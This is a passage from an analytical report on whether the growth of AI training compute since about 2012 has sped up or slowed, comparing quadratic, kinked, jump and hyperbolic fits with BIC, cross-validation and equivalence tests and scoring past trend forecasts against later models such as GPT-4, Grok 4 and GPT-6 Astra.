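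The average growth rate is much easier to measure. Its standard error is 3.46 s / (√n T), which for 100 models over 14 years is 0.010 OOM per year, or 1.4% of a growth rate of 0.70. The same data can therefore determine the average doubling time to within a few days but leave a lot of doubt about whether it has changed.

### Shapes that a quadratic can miss

A quadratic assumes that the growth rate changes by the same amount every year. Growth could also have changed abruptly. A kinked exponential has one growth rate before a break date τ and another after it:

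log₁₀ C(t) = a + bt + Δ × max(0, t − τ)

Δ is the change in the growth rate. A break with a jump adds a further constant J after the break date, so the two lines need not meet. Hyperbolic growth is a smooth alternative in which the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year and reaches zero at a finite date t*:

log₁₀ C(t) = a − m × log₁₀(t* − t)

When growth really has a kink, the quadratic may or may not detect it, depending on the date. Let x be the distance of the break from the middle of the period, as a fraction of half the period. Fitting a quadratic to evenly spaced data with a kink gives

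fitted κ = (15/8) × (Δ/T) × (1 − x²)²

Suppose growth falls from 5x to 3x per year, so that Δ is −0.22. If the slowdown comes midway through a 14-year series, the fitted curvature is −0.030, which is more than five standard errors from zero for 100 models with scatter of 0.4 OOM. If it comes 90% of the way through, the fitted curvature is only −0.004, less than one standard error from zero. The quadratic is therefore weakest at detecting recent slowdowns, the ones forecasters most want to know about. It can also miss two changes that offset each other. If growth sped up at the start of 2016 and slowed by the same amount at the start of 2022, a quadratic fit to 2012–2026 would show no curvature.

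A jump can produce curvature even though the growth rate never changes. The corresponding formula is

fitted κ = 15 × J × x × (1 − x²) / T²

with x negative for a jump before the middle. A one-off tenfold jump at the start of 2023, in a series from 2012 to 2026, gives a fitted curvature of +0.029. An analyst who fitted only the quadratic would conclude that growth was accelerating.

Models with a break have the opposite weakness. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single breakpoint to look for accelerations in AI capabilities, but acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. It therefore makes sense to fit models of both gradual and abrupt changes.

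### Choosing among the shapes

A more flexible shape almost always fits the existing data better, so a fair comparison has to penalise flexibility. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) does this with a charge for each parameter:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the data are under the fitted curve. The shape with the lowest score is the preferred one. With 100 models, each extra parameter adds ln 100 = 4.6 points to the score, so the squared term has to improve the fit by more than 4.6 points to lower the score overall.

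Lohn (2023), in the Georgetown University policy brief *Scaling AI*, treats a BIC difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong evidence. If both shapes seemed equally likely beforehand, a difference of d gives odds of roughly e^(d/2) to 1 for the shape with the lower BIC, so a difference of 2 gives 2.7 to 1 and a difference of 10 gives almost 150 to 1. Someone who initially thought a straight line four times as likely as a kink would still favour the line after a difference of 2 in the kink's favour.

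BIC can be stricter or looser than a 5% t-test, depending on the number of models. With 100 models, the quadratic has the lower BIC when the t ratio on its squared term exceeds 2.14, slightly above the t-test's 1.98. The BIC threshold falls to 1.51 with 14 models, while the t-test's rises to 2.20. Noise around a straight line would pass that lower BIC threshold about one time in six, so a small BIC advantage for the quadratic in a short record series is very weak evidence of curvature.

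Cross-validation instead measures how well each shape predicts data that the analyst held back. In the ten-fold version, the analyst randomly divides the AI models into ten groups, fits each shape to nine of them and predicts the tenth, repeating this until every group has been held back once. For most held-back models, the fitted data include others from the same months, so this mainly tests how well a shape fills gaps in the data.

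A harder test is how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to measures of AI performance, using only the data up to a given date, and scored their predictions for the next six months. It then added one observation and repeated the process. To check how robust the ranking was, it reran the comparison with some observations dropped and kept as a contender any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Its quadratic could bend only upward because the study was looking for acceleration. A test of whether compute growth has slowed must also let the curve bend downward.

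In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI used BIC and ten-fold cross-validation to compare four curves: a simple exponential, an exponential with a kink, an exponential with a jump, and a hyperbola. For the kink and the jump, it chose the date that gave the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten AI models on each side. It then repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 bootstrap resamples and reported how often each alternative beat the simple exponential.

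Those percentages are hard to interpret because resampling favours complicated shapes. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) explains that every bootstrap sample keeps the small chance difference between the original sample and the truth, then adds random variation of its own. As a result, the variance of a simple test statistic doubles, and a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 17% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if growth were purely exponential and an analyst had 100 models, BIC would choose the quadratic in about 3% of original samples but about 13% of bootstrap samples. A shape chosen in 30% of resamples therefore has much less support than it seems, though one chosen in nearly all of them is still well supported.

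Janitza and colleagues discuss drawing smaller samples without replacement as one remedy. The online analysis *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* did something similar for a measure of how long a software task AI can complete. It removed a random 20% of the points several thousand times, each time refitting a line with one break. The middle 90% of break dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024, with half of them after April 2024. Samples that share 80% of their data understate the uncertainty, by about half for a well-behaved estimate, so the real range is probably wider. One commenter with experience of the method warned that break dates are especially unstable when the two slopes are similar.

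### Testing whether curvature is small enough to ignore

Failing to reject zero curvature (κ = 0) doesn't show that growth was exponential. With 14 record-setting models, a test at the 5% level would miss a slowdown from 8.4x to 3.0x per year half the time. Fewer models or noisier estimates would make it more likely to miss real curvature.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Before looking at the results, the analyst picks a margin, the largest curvature that would make no practical difference. The null hypothesis is that the true curvature is at least that large, in either direction. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one against curvature at or below the negative margin and one against curvature at or above the positive margin. If both reject at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins, the data are evidence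 that curvature is negligible.

The two kinds of test can give five combined results, as an online statistics lesson, *Equivalence tests*, points out. Curvature can be significantly different from zero but still negligible, which is common with a lot of data. If it is neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably negligible, the data are too weak to settle the question. The only impossible combination is curvature that is clearly too large to ignore but not significantly different from zero.

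The test's result depends on the margin chosen for κ. Epoch AI's recommended summary of 4x to 5x growth per year suggests a strict margin of 0.0069, the size κ would have if growth drifted from one end of that range to the other over 14 years. With 100 independent models and scatter of 0.4 OOM, the 90% interval extends 0.0091 either side of the estimate, so the test could not pass even if the estimate were zero. Passing would require at least about 170 models, and an 80% chance of passing if growth really were exponential would require about 540.

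A margin of 0.02 is easier to meet, but it would allow growth to fall from 6.9x to 3.6x over the same period. At this margin, the sample of 100 models could pass if its estimated curvature were within about 0.011 of zero, but the sample of 14 record-setters could not pass whatever its estimate. A forecaster would set the margin by working out how much curvature would make a forecast for the year in question too inaccurate to use.

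### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume independent errors, a complete set of models and a curve shape chosen in advance. Data on training compute don't meet any of these assumptions, and most of the failures make curvature look more precisely measured than it is.

Record and top-ten series select models by training compute, the quantity under study, so one unusually large project affects which models enter for years afterwards. The first ten models in a top-ten series also all qualify, however small they are, unless the analyst ranks them against older models too. They lower the early end of the curve, which makes growth appear to slow later.

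The largest of many models also tends to be larger than the largest of a few. If the logarithms of compute follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 models, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of models raises the frontier, but by less than the one before. If the number of models grew exponentially, this alone would bend the record series slightly downward.

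Some series repeat the same record many times. Poleg's *Old/New* plots the monthly running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates. This works well as a chart, but 14 years of monthly values make 168 points, of which perhaps only 14 are new records. Treating all 168 as independent would make the standard error about 3.5 times too small.

Even without repeated values, errors tend to be correlated over time, because models released close together often share hardware, budgets and design ideas. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 100 models carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error of κ rises from 0.0055 to about 0.0095. The same problem arises in testing whether sea level rise is accelerating. *The effect of temporal correlated noise on the sea level rate* (Bos, Williams and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers sometimes ignore the correlation.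 According to a technical note from the European Space Agency (ESA), ignoring it can understate the uncertainty of a trend by up to a factor of ten.

Corrections are available. When Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compared the growth of training costs under two pricing methods, they used a t-test adjusted for correlated residuals. But an adjustment depends on what kind of correlation the analyst assumes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast two models of a technology that improves exponentially. In the first, a fixed line underlies the data and each year's deviation from it is temporary:

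yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

In the second, a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the previous one ended:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost or performance, μ is the average yearly change, and e and n are random shocks. The shocks in a random walk accumulate, so a run of good or bad years can bend the path even if μ is constant. If training compute followed a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.2 OOM, 14 years of data would give κ a standard error of about 0.013. Adding more models per year would hardly reduce this error, since they would only show the same path in finer detail.

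Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts across 53 technologies, particularly over short horizons. Most series had only 15 or 20 points, and the record series for training compute is just as short. Standard tests can't distinguish the two models with so few points, so Farmer and Lafond had to pool the technologies to reach firm conclusions.

Errors that many estimates share are harder to correct. If every estimate from the last two years of a 14-year series were half the true value, the fitted curvature would shift by −0.008, about one and a half standard errors with 100 models. The bootstrap would not reveal this bias, because every resample would contain it.

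Gaps and errors among the newest models can distort κ more than those in the middle of the period, because a model at either end has twice the weight of one in the middle, with the opposite sign. With 100 models, a tenfold error in the newest model's compute estimate moves κ by 0.003. With 14 models, it moves κ by 0.018, which is more than a full standard error. The sensible check is to fill in a range of plausible values for missing models, such as Anthropic's, and see whether the conclusion changes.

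Finally, searching for a break date makes breaks look more significant than they are, because trying every possible date and keeping the best one gives an analyst many chances to find a pattern in noise. Even three independent tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of producing a false alarm. The usual formulas also fail because, if growth has no break, the break date has no true value to estimate, so the test statistic doesn't follow its textbook distribution. Hansen's *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* develops methods for this situation. The basic remedy is to simulate many straight-line data sets with the same scatter and correlation, search each for a break in the same way, and count how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

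Counting the break date as an extra parameter is a rougher way to correct for the search over dates. A kink normally adds two parameters (a slope change and a date), and a jump adds a third. Epoch AI's published scores and p-values imply that it counted three for a kink and four for a kink with a jump, which partly corrects for the search.

The date of a change in trend is hard to pin down, particularly when the analyst doesn't know whether the trend has a kink or a jump. Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017) show in *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* that if the model allows a jump but the trend actually has a kink, the error in the estimated date shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. They recommend using a bootstrap to test each candidate date and keeping every date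 the test does not reject.

### A precedent from information technology

Computer hardware provides a precedent for these tests. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, such as calculations per second and bandwidth per dollar. Five of the series went back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-setting values, partly because the data were incomplete and missing non-record values don't change a series of records.

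Straight-line fits to the logarithms left residuals that were neither random nor independent. The researchers therefore fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter λ and allowed errors to be correlated, with the correlation fading as the time between them grew. A λ of zero gives exponential growth, a positive value gives slower growth and a negative value gives hyperbolic growth. λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so doubling times had been shrinking.

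Nagy and colleagues could not establish which curve should replace the simple exponential. A kinked exponential also beat it in every series, and had a better BIC than the hyperbola in five of the six. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, did almost as well. The differences in BIC were too small to rank the three, although their extrapolations differed greatly. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the kinked curve would forecast well, since a trend that has broken once may break again. The hyperbola implied infinite performance at a finite date, which is physically impossible, and the date was too uncertain to be informative.

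The bend was detectable because the data covered a long period. With the same number of points and the same scatter, curvature can be estimated about 50 times as precisely from a century of data as from 14 years. Farmer and Lafond, citing this work among other studies, suggest that exponential improvement in computing may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. The record of training compute since 2012 is far shorter, so it could look straight even if the long-run trend were curved.

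## What the tests found for different sets of models

In 2024, Epoch AI ran the fullest set of tests, on models released between 2010 and May 2024. No other curve fit the notable models clearly better than a simple exponential. For frontier models, an exponential whose growth rate fell around the start of 2018 fit better in every bootstrap sample, so growth among the very largest models seems to have slowed.

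The table gives each alternative's BIC minus the simple exponential's, so a negative number means the alternative did better. The last column gives the mean squared error on held-out models in cross-validation, first for the simple exponential and then for the kink.

| Models | Kink | Jump | Hyperbola | Samples in which the kink won | Growth after the kink | Held-back error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
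| Notable | +6 | +9 | +3 | 42% | 5.6x | 3.27 / 3.27 |
| Frontier (top ten) | −38 | −44 | +37 | 100% | 3.3x | 0.74 / 0.63 |
| Frontier without two AlphaGo systems | −21 | −19 | +39 | 100% | 4.2x | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Notable language models, from June 2017 | +10 | +12 | +11 | 23% | 6.5x | 2.96 / 3.02 |
| Top ten language models, from June 2017 | −15 | −16 | +19 | 98% | 5.0x | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| Google DeepMind's top models | −26 | −34 | +8 | 100% | 3.5x | 1.37 / 1.42 |

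In the original tables, Epoch AI labels any kink in the trend "discrete acceleration", including the slowdown among frontier models.

### Notable models

For notable models, the kink and the jump each beat the simple exponential in nearly half of the bootstrap samples. This is weak support because resampling favours complicated curves. The fitted date of the kink ranged from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period. In some samples the kink came so late that the fitted growth after it was absurd, and the upper end of the 90% interval for that growth is 107,494x per year.

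If the growth rate in this series did change, it probably increased. The best-fitting kink raises growth to 5.6x per year after December 2018, compared with 4.1x for a single line. Epoch AI also found that the compute of notable models released before June 2020 had grown only 3.2x per year (2.7x to 3.8x). Its chi-squared tests, which are more lenient than BIC here, gave p-values of 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the jump. The BIC result also depends on how many extra parameters are counted for the kink. Epoch AI seems to have counted three, but counting the usual two would have reduced the kink's BIC deficit from 6 points to 0.4, effectively a tie. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

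Epoch AI's data collection may explain part of any apparent speed-up. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes a search of benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, which found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP. No model before 2017 was that large, so the search could add models only at the recent, high end of the database. Any that also met the notability criteria would have steepened the later part of the trend.

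### Frontier models and the slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI prefers the frontier results that leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In those results, growth slowed to 4.2x per year (3.6x to 4.9x) after a break in January 2018. The break could have come anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019, a range that Epoch AI calls an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table. Including the two systems lowers growth after the break to 3.3x per year (2.8x to 4.1x).

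Epoch AI's tables don't give the growth rate before the break, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If the models were evenly spaced in time, compute would have grown about 6.3x per year before 2018 excluding the AlphaGo systems, and 7.3x including them. A quadratic fitted to each kinked line would have a curvature κ of about −0.02 OOM per year squared excluding those systems, and −0.04 including them.

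The hyperbola's BIC was 37 to 39 points worse than the simple exponential's. The penalty for its extra parameter is less than 5 points, so most of the difference comes from a poor fit. This is good evidence against the runaway acceleration that a hyperbola describes. However, Epoch AI did not test any smooth curve that bends downward. A gradual slowdown would also have made the kinked model fit best, so the result doesn't show that growth slowed suddenly.

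It is also unclear how much of the change was a lasting fall in the growth rate. Without the AlphaGo systems, the jump curve scores less than 2 points worse than the kink curve, which is not a significant difference. The jump curve gives later growth of 4.8x per year (3.8x to 6.0x), slightly below the 5.3x from a single line through the whole period. With the AlphaGo systems, the jump curve scores best of the four and gives later growth of 4.4x per year, higher than the 3.3x that Epoch AI quotes in its main text.

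Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every group size from 5 to 20 to check whether the choice of ten models mattered. The jump fit better than the simple exponential in all bootstrap samples at every size, by between 38 and 53 points. For the top ten, the margin was 40 points, much closer to the 44 with the AlphaGo systems than to the 19 without them, so this check seems to have included those systems. The size of the group makes little difference, but the check doesn't show how strong the slowdown would be at each size without the two outliers.

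The slowdown is less certain than a 100% win rate suggests, partly because the kink hardly improves predictions of held-back models. Epoch AI's scores imply that, without the AlphaGo systems, the kink reduces the squared error on the data used for fitting by about 30%. On held-back models, it reduces the error by only 4%, from 0.53 to 0.51, and the trend with a jump does slightly worse than the straight line.

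Epoch AI's scores also treat the models as independent. The 21-point advantage is a gain in fit of about 35 points minus a penalty of about 14. If neighbouring models had correlated errors, and the sample of roughly 96 therefore carried only a third as much information as it seems to, the gain would be about 12 points and the penalty about 10, leaving an advantage of only 1 or 2. Epoch AI didn't measure this correlation, but the amount assumed here isn't extreme for models that share hardware and budgets.

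### Why the AlphaGo systems matter

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, were the first models above 10²³ FLOP. Rahman and colleagues report that the two models used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that the next model of similar scale was Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. These two high points near the middle of the series make growth look faster before them and slower after them. Including them raises the kink's advantage from 21 points to 38.

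Epoch AI leaves them out because they used most of their compute for self-play, which is unusual in machine learning. They also seem to have been unusually expensive. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came out almost three years later.

Another reason to prefer the results without them is that Epoch AI's later, much lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute puts it below several earlier models. If that estimate is right, AlphaGo Zero never set a record, and the stronger slowdown of 2024 came partly from a counting decision that Epoch AI has since changed.

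### Language models and individual companies

Cross-validation shows the clearest slowdown for the top ten language models. Adding a kink in June 2020 reduces the error on held-back models by 18%, and growth after the kink is half the 10x per year given by a single exponential. Language models caught up with the rest of the frontier at that time, so the slowdown is weak evidence about whether developers were finding it harder to enlarge the biggest training runs. For notable language models as a whole, the simple exponential still had the best BIC.

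Epoch AI wanted to know whether Gemini Ultra, Google DeepMind's largest model at the time, marked an acceleration, but the answer changed with the details of the fit. For Google DeepMind's top models, the kink and the jump both had much better BIC scores than the straight line but predicted held-back models less accurately, so Epoch AI kept the simple exponential. It also noted that a slowing trend would fit OpenAI's flagship GPT models better than a straight line, though there were only five of them.

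Epoch AI applied different standards of evidence to different series. It rejected the break for Google DeepMind because cross-validation favored a trend without one, but accepted the break for frontier models even though cross-validation gave it almost no support.

### Earlier signs of a slowdown

In late 2023, Lohn found a slowdown in an earlier version of the database. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line, with slower growth after about 2017, fitted these models much better than a straight one, with a BIC difference of 32 points. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, a similar score that usually penalises extra parameters less, he estimated a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better.

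Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because his selection rule is sensitive to outliers. If AlphaGo Zero holds the record with more than 10²³ FLOP, a later model needs more than 10²² to be included. RoBERTa Large, a Facebook language model from July 2019, used 8.5 × 10²¹ and would be excluded. A single outlier can therefore change which models from the next few years are included, as well as shifting the fitted line directly.

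Lohn also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models. The gap was about 250 days between GPT-1 and GPT-2, 500 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 1,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Longer gaps don't necessarily mean slower growth, because a developer can wait longer and then take a larger step. GPT-4 used almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 4.5x growth per year. That was much slower than the growth between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but close to the usual rate for the frontier. Lohn acknowledged that training compute might be growing more smoothly for models in general than for the largest ones, as Epoch AI found the following year.

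In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues suggested two ways to read the data. The first was that a single trend slowed after 2017. The second, which they preferred, was that companies began a separate line of large-scale models in late 2015. Training compute for these models started two to three orders of magnitude above the main trend and then grew more slowly, while compute for all other models kept doubling every five to six months. They thought a sharp change in funding explained the split.

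Their record series fits the second reading better. Record compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The growth rate barely changed, but the level rose about 300-fold, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the end of the first fitted line to about 10²¹ FLOP at the start of the second. These doubling times are very uncertain because the first period has only seven models and the second only nine.

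### What could have caused it

Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown around 2018. In the early 2010s, machine learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, a situation it calls a "compute overhang". Once developers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by assembling small clusters of GPUs. Training with much more than 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

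Several models fit this explanation. RoBERTa Large came out almost three years after Google's GNMT but used only 1.3 times as much compute, still just under 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 passed 10²³ FLOP the next year, and Epoch AI lists 10,000 processors for it, compared with 1,024 for RoBERTa Large. But on the estimates Epoch AI used in 2024, the AlphaGo systems had already gone far past the supposed barrier in 2017. Epoch AI stresses that it is not confident in the explanation and lacks the information to identify the cause.

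The other candidates come from Sevilla and colleagues, who were trying to explain slow growth among large-scale models from 2016 to 2022:

- The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 raised GPU prices, in Germany and Austria to as much as three times the list price. It came too late to explain a break in 2018.
- Splitting a huge model across many chips is hard, and few teams had the engineers to do it. This is close to Epoch AI's explanation.
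- Budgets may have reached a ceiling. Google's T5 project, by no means the largest of its time, may have cost $10 million in cloud computing.
- Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing them, in which case some of the slowdown would be an illusion.

The small models at the start of a top-ten series could also cause part of the bend. If the ranking ignored models from before 2010, a network from May 2010 that used 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would count as a frontier model, even though a Google language model had used 4,000 times as much compute in 2007.

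### A rough check up to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test for curvature in training compute that runs to 2026. Epoch AI summarises the growth in training compute of top language models since 2020 as a single exponential. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record series to August 2026 and calls its growth exponential, but does not test this. *Historical Baseline* (2026), an automated analysis of Epoch AI's data, leaves testing for a break as an open question.

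Three models are enough for a rough check on the record series. Draw a straight line on the logarithmic chart from AlexNet, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in September 2012, to GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data puts at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. Then take a model from between those dates and measure its height d above the line, in OOM. The parabola through all three points has curvature

κ = −2d / (t × (14 − t))

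where t is the number of years after AlexNet. A model above the line gives negative curvature, meaning that growth was faster before it than after it.

At the midpoint, September 2019, the line passes through 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaGo Zero still held the record then on the old estimates. GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is ten times the line's value, so d is 1 and κ is −2/49, or −0.04. If RoBERTa Large is used instead, the midpoint model falls below the line and κ is +0.016. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero therefore does bring the curvature close to zero, at least at this date.

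Other dates give a different picture. The next table compares large models with the line on the day each came out.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the line | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Sept 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 31 | −0.075 |
| RoBERTa Large | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 0.6 | +0.009 |
| OpenAI Five | Dec 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 2.3 | −0.015 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.4 | −0.030 |
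| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 | −0.012 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | −0.019 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 | −0.038 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 | −0.038 |

Seven of the eight models lie above the line, and none of them is an AlphaGo system. RoBERTa Large is the exception because it came after almost three years in which the largest models had barely grown. GPT-3 is the simplest example of the bend. Compute grew 5.8x per year from AlexNet to GPT-3, and 3.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-3 would lie on a straight line between the other two only if GPT-6 Astra had used 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 22 times the current estimate.

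This is suggestive but much weaker than a proper test. If models typically scatter around the trend by 0.4 OOM, a three-point estimate near the middle of the period has a standard error of about 0.02, so GPT-3's −0.03 is only one and a half standard errors from zero. The eight estimates also share both endpoints, so they are not independent. If GPT-6 Astra used three times its estimated compute, κ would rise by about 0.01 for GPT-3 and 0.02 for GPT-4. The κ estimates would also be too low if the database is missing an even larger model.

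The low starting point also affects the curvature. AlexNet is the conventional start, but the largest model in the data in 2012 was still Google's 2007 language model, at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting from that level in September 2012 changes the curvature from −0.030 to −0.021 for GPT-3 and from −0.075 to −0.058 for GNMT.

### Which series are compatible with zero curvature

Whether growth appears to speed up or slow down can depend on the start date. Compute doubled much more slowly before 2010 than after, so growth has sped up over the whole history of machine learning. No single exponential fits a series that starts in the 1950s, whether it includes all milestone models or only the record-setters among them.

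A series that starts after the slowdown can easily look straight because it is too short to reveal much curvature. With 60 frontier models released between the start of 2018 and May 2024, and scatter of 0.6 orders of magnitude, a standard test would miss a fall in growth from about 9x to 2x per year over that period about half the time. A straight line since 2018 or 2020 is a reasonable summary, but the data don't rule out a substantial bend.

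Growth rates since 2018 also vary with the choice of models. *Historical Baseline* counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten of the preceding year, not of all time, and finds growth of 6.0x per year from 2018 to early 2026. That is faster than the 4.2x Epoch AI found after its 2018 break, though the two estimates use different selection rules and end dates. The same analysis finds growth of only 2.0x per year when it includes every model above 10²³ FLOP, because a fixed floor excludes smaller models from the early years and makes the trend less steep.

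| Series | Start | Compatible with zero curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone models | 1952 | No, growth sped up around 2010 |
| Notable models | 2010 | Yes, though growth may have sped up |
| Frontier models | 2010 | Probably not, growth slowed around 2018 |
| Frontier models | 2018 | Yes, but the series is too short for a strong test |
| Top ten language models | 2017 | No, growth slowed around 2020 |
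| Top language models | 2020 | Yes, but the series is too short for a strong test |
| Record series | 2012 | Doubtful, with most estimates of κ between −0.04 and −0.01 |

The conclusion for frontier models since 2010 is qualified with "probably" because cross-validation supports it only weakly and the errors may be correlated. Epoch AI wrote that the trend had not slowed "in recent years". That is consistent with its finding of a slowdown around 2018, since growth of 4.2x per year after the break is still within its recommended range of 4x to 5x.

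## How well the trend predicted later models

A growth rate that fits past models well can still predict later ones badly. We can score a published trend as a forecast by applying its growth rate to the training compute of a large model the analysts already knew about, then comparing the result with the largest models released afterwards. A large miss shows how far the trend could mislead someone who extrapolated it, but it doesn't mean the analysts made a bad prediction, because they were mostly describing the past.

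### Early trends that missed in opposite directions

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months gave the least accurate prediction. At that rate, training compute would have doubled 9.2 times, growing about 600-fold, in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 used 1.5 to 2.2 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, depending on which older estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, so the forecast was about 270 to 400 times too high.

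Much of this error came from the starting point. AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend that even a doubling time of 5.7 months, which Sevilla and colleagues later found for 2012 to 2022, would have overestimated GPT-3's compute by a factor of 20 to 30. OpenAI's faster rate accounts for the remaining factor of 13. With Epoch AI's revised figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the 3.4-month forecast almost exactly matches GPT-3's compute, but only by luck. Under that revision, the largest model of the time was Google's GNMT, and a forecast starting from GNMT is about 170 times too high.

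OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. By early 2021, Lyzhov was arguing in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

The growth trends that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 underestimated the training compute of later frontier models. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models at the time, used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2021. From that starting point, their doubling time of 5.6 months for all milestone models gives 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a third of what GPT-4 used. Their doubling time of 9.9 months for large-scale models seemed more relevant to the largest models but predicted them less well. It gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, too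 low by a factor of 7, and by December 2023 its prediction was too low by a factor of 10.

### From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI checked its own recommended range of 4x to 5x per year in the same way, starting from GPT-3. That range gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra's, in December 2023. The estimated training compute of both models, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, falls within the predicted ranges.

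This is a weak test, because Epoch AI chose the range in 2024 with both models in its data. It also estimated growth using only data from before GPT-3, and got 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The frontier rate, the natural choice for predicting the largest models, would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of 3.3 and Gemini Ultra's by 5.6. The rate for notable models would have underestimated both by a factor of about 2.6. Epoch AI considered these projections reasonably consistent with what happened, but for December 2023 they range from 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifteenfold difference.

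### Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra

The data for that analysis ended in May 2024, so models released later provide a fairer test. The table starts from GPT-3 for the first three models and from Gemini Ultra for the rest.

| Model | Released | Forecast at 4x to 5x per year (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 to 2.4 times below |
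| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Within range |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Within range |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Top of range |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Within range |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 to 4.4 times below |

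The trend predicted the compute of both xAI models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, very well. However, the Grok 4 figure of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP is uncertain, because Epoch AI based it on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. To reach 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to average 57% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is above the usual 30–50%. If Grok 4 did not use a shorter number format, its compute may have been closer to 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly below the forecast.

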